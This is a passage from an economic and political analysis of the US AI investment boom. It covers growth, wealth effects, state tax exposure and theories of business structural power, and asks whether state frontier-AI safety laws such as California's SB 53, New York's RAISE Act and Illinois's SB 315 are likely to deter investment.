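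Goldman Sachs expects this kind of slowdown without a crash. It projects that AI investment will rise from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, so the annual increase would shrink from 0.7% of GDP to 0.3%. The bank expects the year-over-year increase to be largest in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Hatzius expected the overall boost to growth to peak slightly earlier, in late 2026 or early 2027. A tax change that let companies write off equipment immediately has also encouraged investment, and he expects that effect to fade too.

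Goldman's analysts call the timing of the slowdown a key uncertainty. But if their forecast is roughly right, AI will be adding less to growth as the 2028 presidential election approaches, whether or not Congress has passed any safety rules.

### Share prices and consumer spending

People who own shares tend to spend more when the shares rise in value, even if they sell none of them. Economists call this the wealth effect and usually express it as the extra spending per year for each additional dollar of wealth. The calculation is

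change in annual spending = change in stock wealth × spending per dollar of wealth

Hatzius estimates that AI-related share gains added 0.4 percentage points to US consumer spending growth over the year to October 2026, equivalent to 0.25% of GDP. The GDP figure is nearly as large as Furman's 0.3% estimate for the data center boom.

Baker gives the channel more weight, based on the third-quarter figures. The total wage bill had risen only 0.6% in a year, after inflation, which he considers too little to support 3.8% growth in consumer spending. Some households were saving less, but he thinks it mattered more that richer households were probably spending because of their stock gains. The inference is plausible but indirect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*, reports that real consumer spending stalled in September, shortly before the S&P 500 share index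 reached its record on October 6.

Estimates of the wealth effect differ by a factor of five. The standard estimate is that each extra dollar of stock wealth raises spending by 3.2 cents a year. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) reached this figure by comparing local areas whose residents owned different amounts of stock. When a rising national market increased local stock wealth, employment and pay rose in industries that serve local customers, but employment did not change in industries that sell to the rest of the country. This is what one would expect if shareholders were spending more near home.

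Oxford Economics puts the current figure at 5 cents, up from less than 2 in 2010 (Ma, 2025). Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, a study for the Atlanta Fed, also find that the effect has strengthened. Furman reached the opposite conclusion in November 2026, according to Baker (2026) in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*. He argued that the effect had been only about 1 cent since the pandemic, because consumption was not an unusually large share of GDP despite the huge rise in stock wealth.

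Baker replies that many homeowners may think of high mortgage and tax bills as spending, although the national accounts do not count them as consumption. He estimates that this could account for about $530 billion a year, or 1.6% of GDP, but admits that the idea is speculative. If Furman is right, the stock market explains much less of the strong third quarter than Baker suggested in October. A Federal Reserve (2025) note gives another reason for caution. Its model, in which spending depends on income and rises by about 3.5 cents per dollar of wealth, fitted the data well until 2011, but its errors from 2012 to 2019 were in the same direction and averaged 4%.

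The amount of wealth at risk is also uncertain. Baker calculates that a 30% fall in share prices would erase $24 trillion of wealth, which implies a market worth about $80 trillion. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, puts households' corporate shares at about $40 trillion. Later price rises may explain some of the gap. Foreigners also own many American shares, and their losses would have little effect on American consumer spending. The next table uses the lower total, so a 30% fall costs households $12 trillion.

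| Estimate | Spending per dollar of stock wealth | Annual spending lost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Baker | 1 cent | $120 billion | 0.4% |
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 3.2 cents | $384 billion | 1.1% |
| Oxford Economics, in Ma | 5 cents | $600 billion | 1.8% |

Using the larger total and 3 cents per dollar, Baker gets $720 billion, or a little over 2% of GDP. The Economist, in an article reprinted as The Nightly's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand*, estimated that a fall like the dot-com crash would reduce consumer spending by 1.6% of GDP. It judged that this would be much larger than the effect of lost AI investment, much of which pays for imported chips. The table supports that ranking, since even the lowest estimate is about three times the net loss from a 25% cut in AI investment. But some of the lost consumer spending would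 also have gone to imports, and the Federal Reserve could offset part of the loss by cutting interest rates.

The autumn of 2026 provided a small test. The S&P 500 fell more than 11% below its October record and was still 5.3% below it on December 1, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). If household portfolios moved with the index, a 5.3% loss would be about $2.1 trillion. At 3.2 cents per dollar of lost wealth, that would reduce annual spending by about $68 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* that consumer sentiment rose in November, partly because gas prices had eased. But sentiment is a poor substitute for spending data, and people take time to adjust their budgets.

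When the S&P 500 fell 4.4% on November 5, KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) cited the cost of AI infrastructure and possible regulation after the midterm elections as causes. Salina Post's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) added high interest rates. Officials concerned about consumer spending may therefore worry about how investors would react to a proposed rule, even if the rule would barely affect construction. Ma similarly concludes that a stronger wealth effect gives the Federal Reserve and Congress more reason to support share prices.

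### Borrowing and retirement savings

Technology companies paid for the early part of the boom mostly from their own cash flow. As spending outgrew that cash, they turned to lenders. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon issued nearly $90 billion of bonds in the last quarter of 2025, according to Wells. In one deal that year, Meta arranged $29 billion for a data center expansion, including $26 billion of debt. Edwards cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related companies accounted for 30% of the net new supply of dollar corporate credit in 2025.

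If demand for AI disappoints, shareholders take the first losses, and lenders lose money when a borrower cannot pay. The San Francisco Fed expects a small group of large companies to bear most of the cost. Amazon and Microsoft, which earn large profits from other businesses, should be able to absorb losses more easily than a data center developer with one tenant and heavy debt. Wells describes how losses could spread from such a developer to pension funds, mutual funds and insurance companies.

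Retirement savers can lose money even if no borrower defaults, because the largest AI companies make up a large share of the index funds in ordinary retirement accounts. A saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund on October 6 had less than $89,000 at the November low and about $94,700 on December 1. A 30-year-old can wait for a recovery, but someone about to retire may have to spend less. A public pension fund with poor returns may need larger contributions from taxpayers.

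### Tax revenue and the case of California

AI investment brings the federal government little corporate tax at first. Under the immediate write-off, a profitable company that buys $10 billion of servers can deduct the full cost that year. At the 21% federal rate, this cuts its tax bill for the year by up to $2.1 billion, in exchange for smaller deductions later. A sudden halt in purchases could raise corporate tax receipts for a while if profits held up. The government stands to lose more from lower taxes on share gains and technology workers' pay.

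California is more exposed to this than any other state. It is home to Nvidia, Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, it gets most of its general revenue from personal income tax, and it taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages. Technology companies also promise many employees a fixed number of shares as part of their pay, and the state taxes those shares as wages, based on their value on the day the employee receives them.

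Tax receipts from this kind of pay therefore move directly with share prices. The Korea Times reported that Nvidia's shares on December 1 were roughly 34% below their October 6 record. Shares worth $100,000 at the record were worth about $66,000 by then. At an illustrative state tax rate of 10%, an employee who received them on December 1 would owe about $6,600 instead of $10,000, even though the job and the number of shares were the same.

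In *California's Fiscal Outlook* (2025), the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office attributed strong income-tax receipts to enthusiasm about AI, which had raised share prices and technology workers' pay. It also warned that the stock market might be overheated. Even with these receipts, the office projected a budget shortfall of nearly $18 billion for 2026–27 and about $35 billion a year from 2027–28. Constitutional rules on school funding and reserves had absorbed almost all of the extra revenue. If revenue fell, the same rules would require less spending, which would soften the effect on the budget, but schools would bear part of the loss.

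After the dot-com crash, California's income-tax revenue fell by about a quarter in a single fiscal year. The state must balance its budget annually, so lawmakers facing such a drop have to cut spending, draw on reserves, shift costs into later years or raise taxes, whereas the federal government can borrow. California still passed a safety law for frontier AI developers in 2025, even though fiscal exposure alone would have made it one of the governments least willing to constrain AI companies.

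### Few permanent jobs

A data center employs far more people during construction than in operation. Virginia's legislative audit commission found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employs about 50 people full-time, roughly half of them contractors. Construction can employ about 1,500 workers at its peak, but usually for only 12 to 18 months. When construction labor is scarce, some of those workers would otherwise be building homes or offices, so the net gain in jobs is smaller.

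This weakens the political tie between AI investment and voters. When a car factory with 3,000 employees is at risk, its workers, their families and the shops they use know what they stand to lose, and their representatives hear from them. When a data center project stalls, the staff jobs lost are ones that nobody holds yet. Construction workers and their unions benefit from the building phase, but they need a steady supply of projects rather than any particular one. Shareholders have more money at stake, but they live all over the country, and few would trace a fall in their retirement accounts to one AI law.

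Local governments are a partial exception. The Virginia commission found that data centers supplied as much as 31% of local revenue in one of the places with an established industry. That money can pay for schools or keep other taxes down. Residents elsewhere may see mainly the power lines and electricity bills. In the November 2026 midterms, candidates who wanted to slow data center construction won both federal and state races, as Troise and Veiga reported, during an investment boom that was supposed to make such positions politically risky.

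## Why governments avoid deterring private investment

Voters notice when the economy slows and usually blame the government, but few can tell whether an AI law has delayed a data center. Since the 1970s political scientists have argued that this gives investors influence over policy even when no company lobbies, because governments avoid policies that might deter investment. The early work was about taxes, pollution limits and labor laws, and scholars have only recently applied the argument to AI companies.

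### Lindblom's argument

Charles Lindblom gave the clearest statement of the theory in *The Market as Prison* (1982), an essay that Ferguson and Rogers reprinted in *The Political Economy*. Market societies leave much of their most important organizing work to business people, who decide what to build, where to build it and how many workers to hire. A government can order its own officials to do their jobs. It can't order a company to expand, so it has to make expansion worth the company's while. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

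1. A reform that business people dislike, such as a higher tax or a pollution limit, lowers the profits they expect.
2. They invest less and hire fewer people.
3. Unemployment rises or the economy slows, which hurts many people with no connection to the reform.
4. Voters remove the officials in power, while the executives who cut investment keep their jobs.
5. Officials foresee all this and drop the reform, or never propose it.

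Lindblom called this loss of investment an "automatic punishing recoil" because nobody has to intend the punishment. A manager who cancels an expansion because new rules are coming is being prudent. Other groups have no equivalent power. Workers have to organize before they can strike and can't strike often, and a discontented profession rarely slows the whole economy. Because companies act on what they expect, even a debate about reform can reduce investment.

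The evidence in the essay is mostly anecdotal. A chemical plant in Lindblom's town gave off a smell that irritated people's eyes, and the town and state hesitated to act because the plant might move to another state. Congress had also restricted the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, for fear that a vigorous regulator would discourage investment. Ordinary lobbying could explain the restrictions on the Commission just as well.

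Lindblom conceded that the mechanism slows reform but doesn't stop it. Governments often offset the cost of a new rule with a tax break or a loan guarantee. Businesses also exaggerate the harm that rules do to them. Chrysler, for example, blamed environmental rules for its financial troubles, a claim Lindblom thought was almost certainly false. Exaggeration can work because an official who can't tell a bluff from a real threat may give in to both.

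"Prison" is also a loaded word for some of this restraint. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. No serious party proposes this, because the job losses would outweigh the gains. An official who holds back for that reason may be doing what voters would want.

### Business confidence

In an essay first published in 1977 and included in *Revising state theory* (1987), the sociologist Fred Block explained how thousands of separate business decisions add up to pressure on a government. Block argued that "state managers", the politicians and senior officials who run a government, need a reasonable level of economic activity whatever their ideology, because a slump reduces tax revenue and public support and makes borrowing harder.

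Private investment largely determines the level of economic activity, and it depends partly on what Block calls business confidence. Each company judges whether the country is stable, whether taxes will rise, and whether officials will interfere. Business confidence is the sum of these judgments. It is shortsighted because investors consider political events only as they might affect the market. Investors might sell their shares in AI companies on the day a legislature proposed a safety rule, even if the rule could help the industry by preventing a disaster that would turn customers against all of its products.

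Block's main example is much more extreme than American AI policy. A left-wing government wins an election and attempts major reforms, as in Chile under Salvador Allende. Speculators sell the currency because they expect inflation. Money leaves the country, and the government responds with controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. The controls alarm domestic companies, which stop investing, and the government loses support as unemployment and shortages spread. Every investor in this sequence could be acting independently.

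Block treated lobbying, donations and the appointment of business people to government posts as secondary to business confidence. These activities are forms of instrumental power, which requires money, staff and access and often leaves a record in lobbying reports and campaign accounts. Business confidence is a source of structural power, which requires no organization and may leave no record, because it can keep a proposal from being written.

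Structural and instrumental power overlap in practice. Officials respond to the loss of investment they expect, and much of their information about it comes from companies. A lobbyist who warns that a bill will send data centers abroad is using instrumental power to make structural power look larger. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) identifies 27 patterns of corporate influence over AI regulation and the public narrative about it.

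Governments grew more in the 20th century than an investor veto would seem to allow. Block gives two reasons. First, war, depression and postwar reconstruction weaken the veto. In a depression, for instance, investment is already so low that the threat of a further fall loses its force, while voters demand action. Second, strong popular pressure can win concessions even in ordinary times, partly because new programs give officials more power. But officials tend to design those concessions to offend business as little as possible.

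### A tax that does not reduce investment

Lindblom and Block both assumed that measures which cost investors money reduce investment. Przeworski and Wallerstein tested this assumption with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988). They concluded that it is false under the right taxes and transfers, which let a government choose almost any division of consumption between workers and owners while private investment continues.

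The right tax, in their model, falls on the profits that owners take out and consume, and exempts the profits they reinvest. A profits tax with an immediate deduction for new equipment works in much the same way. Suppose a company buys $100 million of servers that will later bring in $120 million, and it has enough other profits to use the deduction in full:

| Tax rate at purchase | Tax rate when revenue arrives | Cost after tax | Revenue after tax | Return |
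|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $100 million | $120 million | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | $80 million | $96 million | 20% |
| 20% | 40% | $80 million | $72 million | −10% |
| 40% | 40% | $60 million | $72 million | 20% |

If the tax rate stays constant, the government in effect pays a share of the cost and takes the same share of the revenue, so the return stays at 20%. In the third row, the company instead expects the rate to rise from 20% to 40% after it buys the servers, so it would deduct the cost at 20% and pay tax on the revenue at 40%. It would do better to wait until the 40% rate is in force. If it then expects that rate to last, the purchase is as attractive as it would be with no tax.

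Przeworski and Wallerstein call the theory false in a static sense but possibly true in a dynamic one, because investment falls while companies anticipate a redistributive policy and recovers after the policy takes effect. A government that drops the policy during the debate because investment is falling will not see that recovery.

Safety rules differ from taxes of this kind because a duty to delay or withhold a model reduces the revenue from the servers, and no deduction makes the servers cheaper. The static result is therefore little reassurance about AI rules that restrict products. The point about anticipation applies better to them, since a vague bill that might pass next year could deter more investment than a settled law with known costs.

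### The option to leave

In a 2002 study of the origins of the American welfare state, Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued that structural power varies with how easily a company can escape a rule by moving. While the states made social policy, an employer could respond to a new payroll cost by moving, or threatening to move, to a state that didn't impose it. After Congress created national programs in the 1930s, moving to another state was much less useful. Lindblom's chemical plant fits this account, because the town and state most feared that it would move away, and a national pollution limit would have removed that option.

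Whether an AI company can avoid a rule by moving depends on what the rule applies to. A county that restricts data centers can lose a project to the next county. A state law that covers every model sold to the state's residents is harder to avoid, because a company that moves its headquarters must still comply or give up those customers. Structural power should therefore be strong in local decisions about construction and weaker when a large market regulates what companies sell there.

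National governments worry about other countries instead. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), an article on AI and international law, says that regulating too little may expose citizens to risk, while regulating too much may limit innovation or drive it elsewhere. A dangerous model built abroad could also harm a country with strict rules of its own. *The Closing Window* predicts that governments will accept lasting restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same. A government could therefore hesitate to adopt a strict rule even if it didn't care about losing investment.

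A developer can leave most easily before construction starts, when it can still make several sites compete for the project. The finished building and its grid connection can't be moved, which gives the government more bargaining power. Developers therefore try to secure tax breaks and power contracts in advance. The government's advantage may not last long in AI, because a company soon has to replace its servers and can then decide whether to reinvest in the same place.

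### Public attention

Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan for *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011). These rules determine who controls large companies, but few voters follow them. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, managers generally got the rules they wanted, and the rules differed between countries because managers wanted different things. Culpepper attributes the managers' success to their lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference to business expertise, and considers campaign donations less important.

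Executive pay, by contrast, made headlines, and managers had less control over the result. The chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* summarizes the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up," where salience means how much the public cares about an issue.

Attention weakens instrumental power, which includes lobbying and deference, but it is less clear that it weakens structural power too. A legislator who stops deferring to AI companies' experts still has to worry about a fall in investment, and voters who fear AI may also fear for their jobs. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes a Swiss vote on an inheritance tax in which attention helped business. Business associations united against the tax and presented it as a threat to small and medium-sized companies. The press took up the argument, which helped turn voters against the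 tax. Yet Swiss business lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay.

The effect therefore depends on what people pay attention to. Debate about an AI system that injured people favors regulation, but debate about the construction jobs lost when a data center is canceled may weaken support for it. Attention can also divide an industry. After the financial crisis, when it became clear that the British government would impose structural reforms on large banks, each bank concentrated on its own problems and their common interests mattered less.

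### Supervision during booms

Financial history suggests that governments are especially reluctant to interfere during an investment boom. In *Regulatory Cycles* (2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, Jihad Dagher examined ten notorious financial booms and busts since the 18th century. During the booms, governments tended to relax rules, subsidize credit and supervise lenders more lightly.

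Structural power helps explain this pattern. As a boom continues, more jobs, tax revenue and household wealth depend on it, so an interruption would do more damage. Caution also becomes harder to argue for. A bank supervisor who wants lenders to hold more capital can't point to failed banks while borrowers are repaying their loans, and one who warned of trouble two years ago appears to have been wrong.

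Dagher's sample can't show how common the pattern is, because it consists of famous booms that ended in crises. If a government tightened supervision early and avoided a crash, the episode would probably not be famous enough to include. The comparison with AI is also loose, because the danger in a credit boom comes from the growth in lending itself, whereas an AI model could cause serious harm whether or not the data centers behind it were a good investment.

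A boom can also make regulation easier to accept, because losing 0.1 percentage points of growth matters less to an official when the economy is growing by 4% than when it is barely growing. Officials are in the most awkward position when a single industry is booming and the rest of the economy is stagnant, which is how many economists described the United States in early 2025.

Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue instead that scandal matters more than the economic cycle in determining when governments act. *Billionaire Backlash* holds that even the 2008 financial crisis was not enough by itself to produce strong regulation, according to a review in Prospect. Tanguay's review of the book lists the conditions they consider necessary: anger, information clear enough for people to see who is being harmed, and existing public support for action. All of these were present after Americans learned that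 Goldman Sachs had bet against mortgage securities it was selling to its own clients. In 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened restrictions on large banks.

Culpepper and Lee contrast this with the case of Exxon, which ignored its own scientists' warnings about climate change for years. The subject aroused less anger and became highly partisan, and climate bills failed. If Culpepper and Lee are right, a scandal could lead to AI regulation even during a boom, while a crash in AI shares might not. Their account is compatible with Dagher's, since a boom may make officials reluctant to regulate and a scandal may overcome that reluctance.

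### An official's choice: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. An official faces an election in one year and is considering a safety rule that would reduce GDP by 0.1% before the vote, a one-time loss of about $34 billion. Without the rule, an AI accident costing $1 trillion has a 2% chance of happening each year. The rule would halve that chance for ten years.

The rule would avoid an expected 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion of harm a year. Ignoring discounting, this comes to $10 billion before the election and $90 billion after it. The country would gain $100 billion at a cost of $34 billion, so the rule is worth having.

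An official who wants to win the election counts differently. Voters will notice slower growth, but they give little credit for an accident that didn't happen. The official supports the rule only if

v × B₁ + w × B₂ > C

B₁ is the harm avoided before the election, B₂ is the harm avoided afterward, and C is the growth lost before the election. The weights v and w measure how much the official values B₁ and B₂, respectively. For example, v might be 0.2 and w 0.05 when few people are paying attention to AI, and rise to 1 and 0.3 when many are.

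| Public attention | Cost of the rule | Benefit as the official counts it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $34 billion | 0.2 × 10 + 0.05 × 90 = $6.5 billion | Oppose |
| Low | $3 billion | $6.5 billion | Support |
| High | $34 billion | 1 × 10 + 0.3 × 90 = $37 billion | Support |

The second row optimistically assumes that the cheaper rule works equally well. A disclosure duty that prevented only a tenth of the harm would have to cost less than $650 million to win support while attention was low. The official's estimate of C also matters more than the true figure, so a $3 billion rule will fail if companies persuade the official that it will cost $34 billion.

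An official can be right to oppose the rule even after considering the long term. If the $34 billion loss recurred every year for ten years, the rule would cost $340 billion to avoid $100 billion of harm.

### Structural power and AI companies

Some recent work on AI uses "structural power" in the broader sense of the political economist Susan Strange, meaning the power to shape the framework within which others act. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies it to the financing of AI. Companies with privileged access to capital can build infrastructure faster, influence which technologies develop and collect income from everyone who later depends on them. They would keep this power even if AI investment stopped adding to growth.

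Governments also depend on technology companies as suppliers. *Infrastructural Capture*, an essay from the Austrian research institute oiip, argues that the United States increasingly carries out essential state functions on the platforms and clouds of a few private companies. An agency that can't work without a company's cloud has reason to avoid conflict with that company in a recession as well as a boom. This dependence could therefore produce the same leniency as dependence on economic growth.

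Other writers stay closer to Lindblom. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, explains uneven AI governance using the theory that states often have incentives to rely on powerful corporations instead of constraining them. It is a position paper, mainly about the political role of AI workers, and applies the theory without testing it. Tan (2026), in *Politics & Society*, connects the industry's growing need for expensive assets with a "techno-nationalist alliance" between its leaders and the state. As companies invest more in these assets, governments have more investment to lose, but the companies also have more money tied up in places they can't easily leave.

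Two of Culpepper's general points about structural power fit AI well. First, governments and companies depend on each other. Ireland needed American technology companies, and they came to rely on Ireland's tax policies and its support in European negotiations. AI companies similarly need governments for permits, electricity and export policy. Second, structural power belongs to particular companies. Hungary's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks while courting German car makers, because its growth depended on their factories.

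By this logic, the companies that build data centers should have more structural power than a frontier lab that rents space in them. A government could treat one lab harshly while still supporting the industry, provided that other customers would rent the computing power instead. EUIdeas' *Between retreat and return* argues that the state is not in retreat despite the structural power of large technology companies, and mentions the dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over military uses of AI. That dispute suggests that a government's need for AI investment doesn't protect every AI company from government pressure.

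### What the theory predicts for AI

Officials who depend on AI investment will probably cite growth when they oppose AI rules, particularly when the rest of the economy is weak. This prediction is the easiest to confirm but the least informative, because officials with other motives might make the same argument.

Governments that want to avoid deterring private investment are likely to resist rules more strongly when they expect them to be costly. They would probably accept duties to publish safety plans or report incidents more readily than limits on training or releasing models, and they would be especially protective of data center construction. When public pressure forces them to act, they are likely to choose the versions of rules that investors mind least. They may still strongly resist a cheap rule if they believe it will lead to expensive ones.

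Officials' resistance to regulating AI should weaken when the public pays attention to its risks, especially after an incident with an identifiable culprit and victims. The failure of climate legislation suggests that general unease may not be enough. If officials expect a rule to cause a large loss of jobs or savings, public attention could instead strengthen their resistance.

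## Whether safety rules would reduce AI investment

The effect of AI rules on investment depends on the rule, although opponents who cite economic growth usually assume that investment would fall. The table ranks five kinds of rules by their likely effect on national AI investment, from smallest to largest.

| Kind of rule | How it could reduce investment | Likely national effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Staff time, fees and fines | Too small to measure |
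| Audits | Auditors' fees and staff time | Too small to measure |
| Local siting rules | Canceled, delayed or moved projects | Small while other sites are available |
| Testing, with a power to block release | Lost or delayed revenue from a model | Small if officials rarely block a model, large if they often do |
| Limits on training compute, or a slowdown | Lower expected profits from future models | Possibly very large |

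The last two rows are the least certain, because the existing state laws on frontier AI contain no rules of either kind.

### What the three state laws require

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and its final version in March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws cover models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

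The laws cover catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

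The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must also publish a report with each new model and send the state a summary every three months of any risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The law protects whistleblowers, but it does not let the state stop a release.

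The final New York text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of this and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the supervising office's costs. This resembles a licensing requirement, but the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts.

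Illinois also requires an annual audit. An independent auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law firm expects few candidates to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety and many safety researchers lack audit experience.

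| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
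| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Costs and fines compared with capex

Even a critic's estimate of the cost of compliance is small. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading language models how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with a stricter draft of the RAISE Act. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 a year after that. At an illustrative $200 an hour, the highest figure comes to $562,000, or about 0.0003% of the roughly $200 billion Alphabet plans to invest in 2026. Estimates from language models are weak evidence, but even a cost a hundred times higher would be about 0.03% of that investment.

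Audits cost more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that the simplest kind costs $300,000–600,000 and the most demanding kinds cost several million dollars a year. The audit Illinois requires is a check on compliance, which seems closer to the simplest kind, although a shortage of qualified auditors could raise the price.

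The fines are also small. A developer that broke each of the three laws 11 times and paid the maximum every time would pay $73 million in total. California could collect $11 million, at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois could each collect $31 million, with $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other ten.

| Cost to the developer | Amount | Share of $200 billion in capex |
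|---|---|---|
| First-year compliance, highest estimate | $0.56 million | 0.0003% |
| Demanding audit (assuming $5 million) | $5 million | 0.0025% |
| Failing to file in New York for a year, at $1,000 a day | $0.37 million | 0.0002% |
| Eleven maximum fines in each state | $73 million | 0.037% |

Capital spending is a poor basis for judging these costs at a lab that rents its computing power, though it is a fair one for Alphabet. For a company just above the revenue threshold of $500 million, a $5 million audit would equal 1% of its revenue, and the $73 million in fines would equal almost 15%. OpenAI and Anthropic are far above the threshold.

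Major developers were also already doing much of the work the laws require. The California and New York legislatures both noted that these companies published safety frameworks voluntarily. The laws limit some of the indirect costs of disclosure by letting companies redact trade secrets and by exempting incident reports from public records requests.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher figure from Europe, a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. It also mentions costs of up to €400,000 for some types of system. That would be about 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million system but 0.04% of the cost of a €1 billion frontier model, so percentages for small systems don't apply to frontier labs. Fixed paperwork costs are mainly a problem for small companies, and the revenue threshold spares them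 most of the paperwork.

Earlier drafts of the state laws would have cost developers more. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports projections that training a frontier model will cost $1–3 billion in late 2027. If computing made up all of a $3 billion training cost, the penalty for a repeat violation could have reached $900 million. New York's maximum fines were originally ten times as high as in the final law, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

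### Investment after the laws passed

Investment kept rising after each law. The four largest spenders invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald, 84% more than a year earlier. His growth rates and running total imply the following path:

| Quarter | Capex of the four companies | State law |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | About $114 billion | California signs SB 53 the day before the quarter ends |
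| First quarter of 2026 | About $133 billion | SB 53 takes effect; New York signs the final RAISE Act |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About $172 billion | |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About $210 billion | Illinois signs SB 315 |

These figures make a large deterrent effect very unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. Demand for computing power exceeded supply throughout 2026, and spending might have grown slightly faster without the laws. Companies also can't quickly cancel purchases they have committed to, and Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September.

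The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, so it is too early to judge what they cost. But companies had known about both for months when they told investors in October that capital spending would rise again in 2027. If they expected the laws to make AI much less profitable, they had reason to cut back before the first deadline.

### A power to block releases

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the bill left open which risks were "unreasonable" and which safeguards were "appropriate". Legislators dropped the prohibition, which was the provision most likely to affect investment, from the final law.

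The cost of such a power depends on how long it delays a model and what the company can do with its servers in the meantime. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs nearly $40 billion, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. If 65% of that goes to servers and networking equipment with a useful life of six years, as at Alphabet, the equipment loses value at a rate of

$26 billion / 6 = $4.3 billion a year

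A three-month delay that left the whole site idle would therefore waste about $1.1 billion of equipment. In practice, the lab could use most of the servers to run its existing models. If a fifth of the servers stood idle, the waste would be about $0.2 billion, still more than 40 times the cost of a $5 million audit. The lab would also lose the revenue the new model would have earned, and some customers might move to a competitor.

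A fixed testing period would cost a company less than an open-ended one, because the company could start the tests earlier and plan its release around them. If an official could block a model for loosely defined reasons, the company couldn't know before spending a billion dollars on training whether it would be allowed to sell the result. Investors would want a higher expected return to accept that risk, even if the official never blocked anything.

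### Limits on training compute

A limit on the computing power that a developer may use to train a model could reduce investment before it restricted a single company. Investors in a frontier lab are paying largely for profits from models that do not exist yet. The fall in a lab's value when a cap becomes credible is roughly

fall in value = p × s × F

Here p is the probability investors assign to the cap, s is the share of profits from future models that the cap would eliminate, and F is the part of the lab's value that depends on those models. For example, a hypothetical lab is worth $1 trillion, of which $800 billion depends on future models. If investors see a 25% chance of a cap that would halve the profits from those models, the lab loses 0.25 × 0.5 × $800 billion = $100 billion, or 10% of its value.

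A lower valuation leaves a lab with less money for computing power. If Anthropic's valuation had been 10% lower in its $65 billion funding round, the same stake would have raised $58.5 billion. The $6.5 billion difference is over a thousand times the cost of a demanding audit. Hyperscalers that expect labs to rent less capacity have reason to build less. They have also become more exposed to investors' opinions. Free cash flow, the cash a company has left after capex, fell 70% in a year at the four largest spenders, to $62 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

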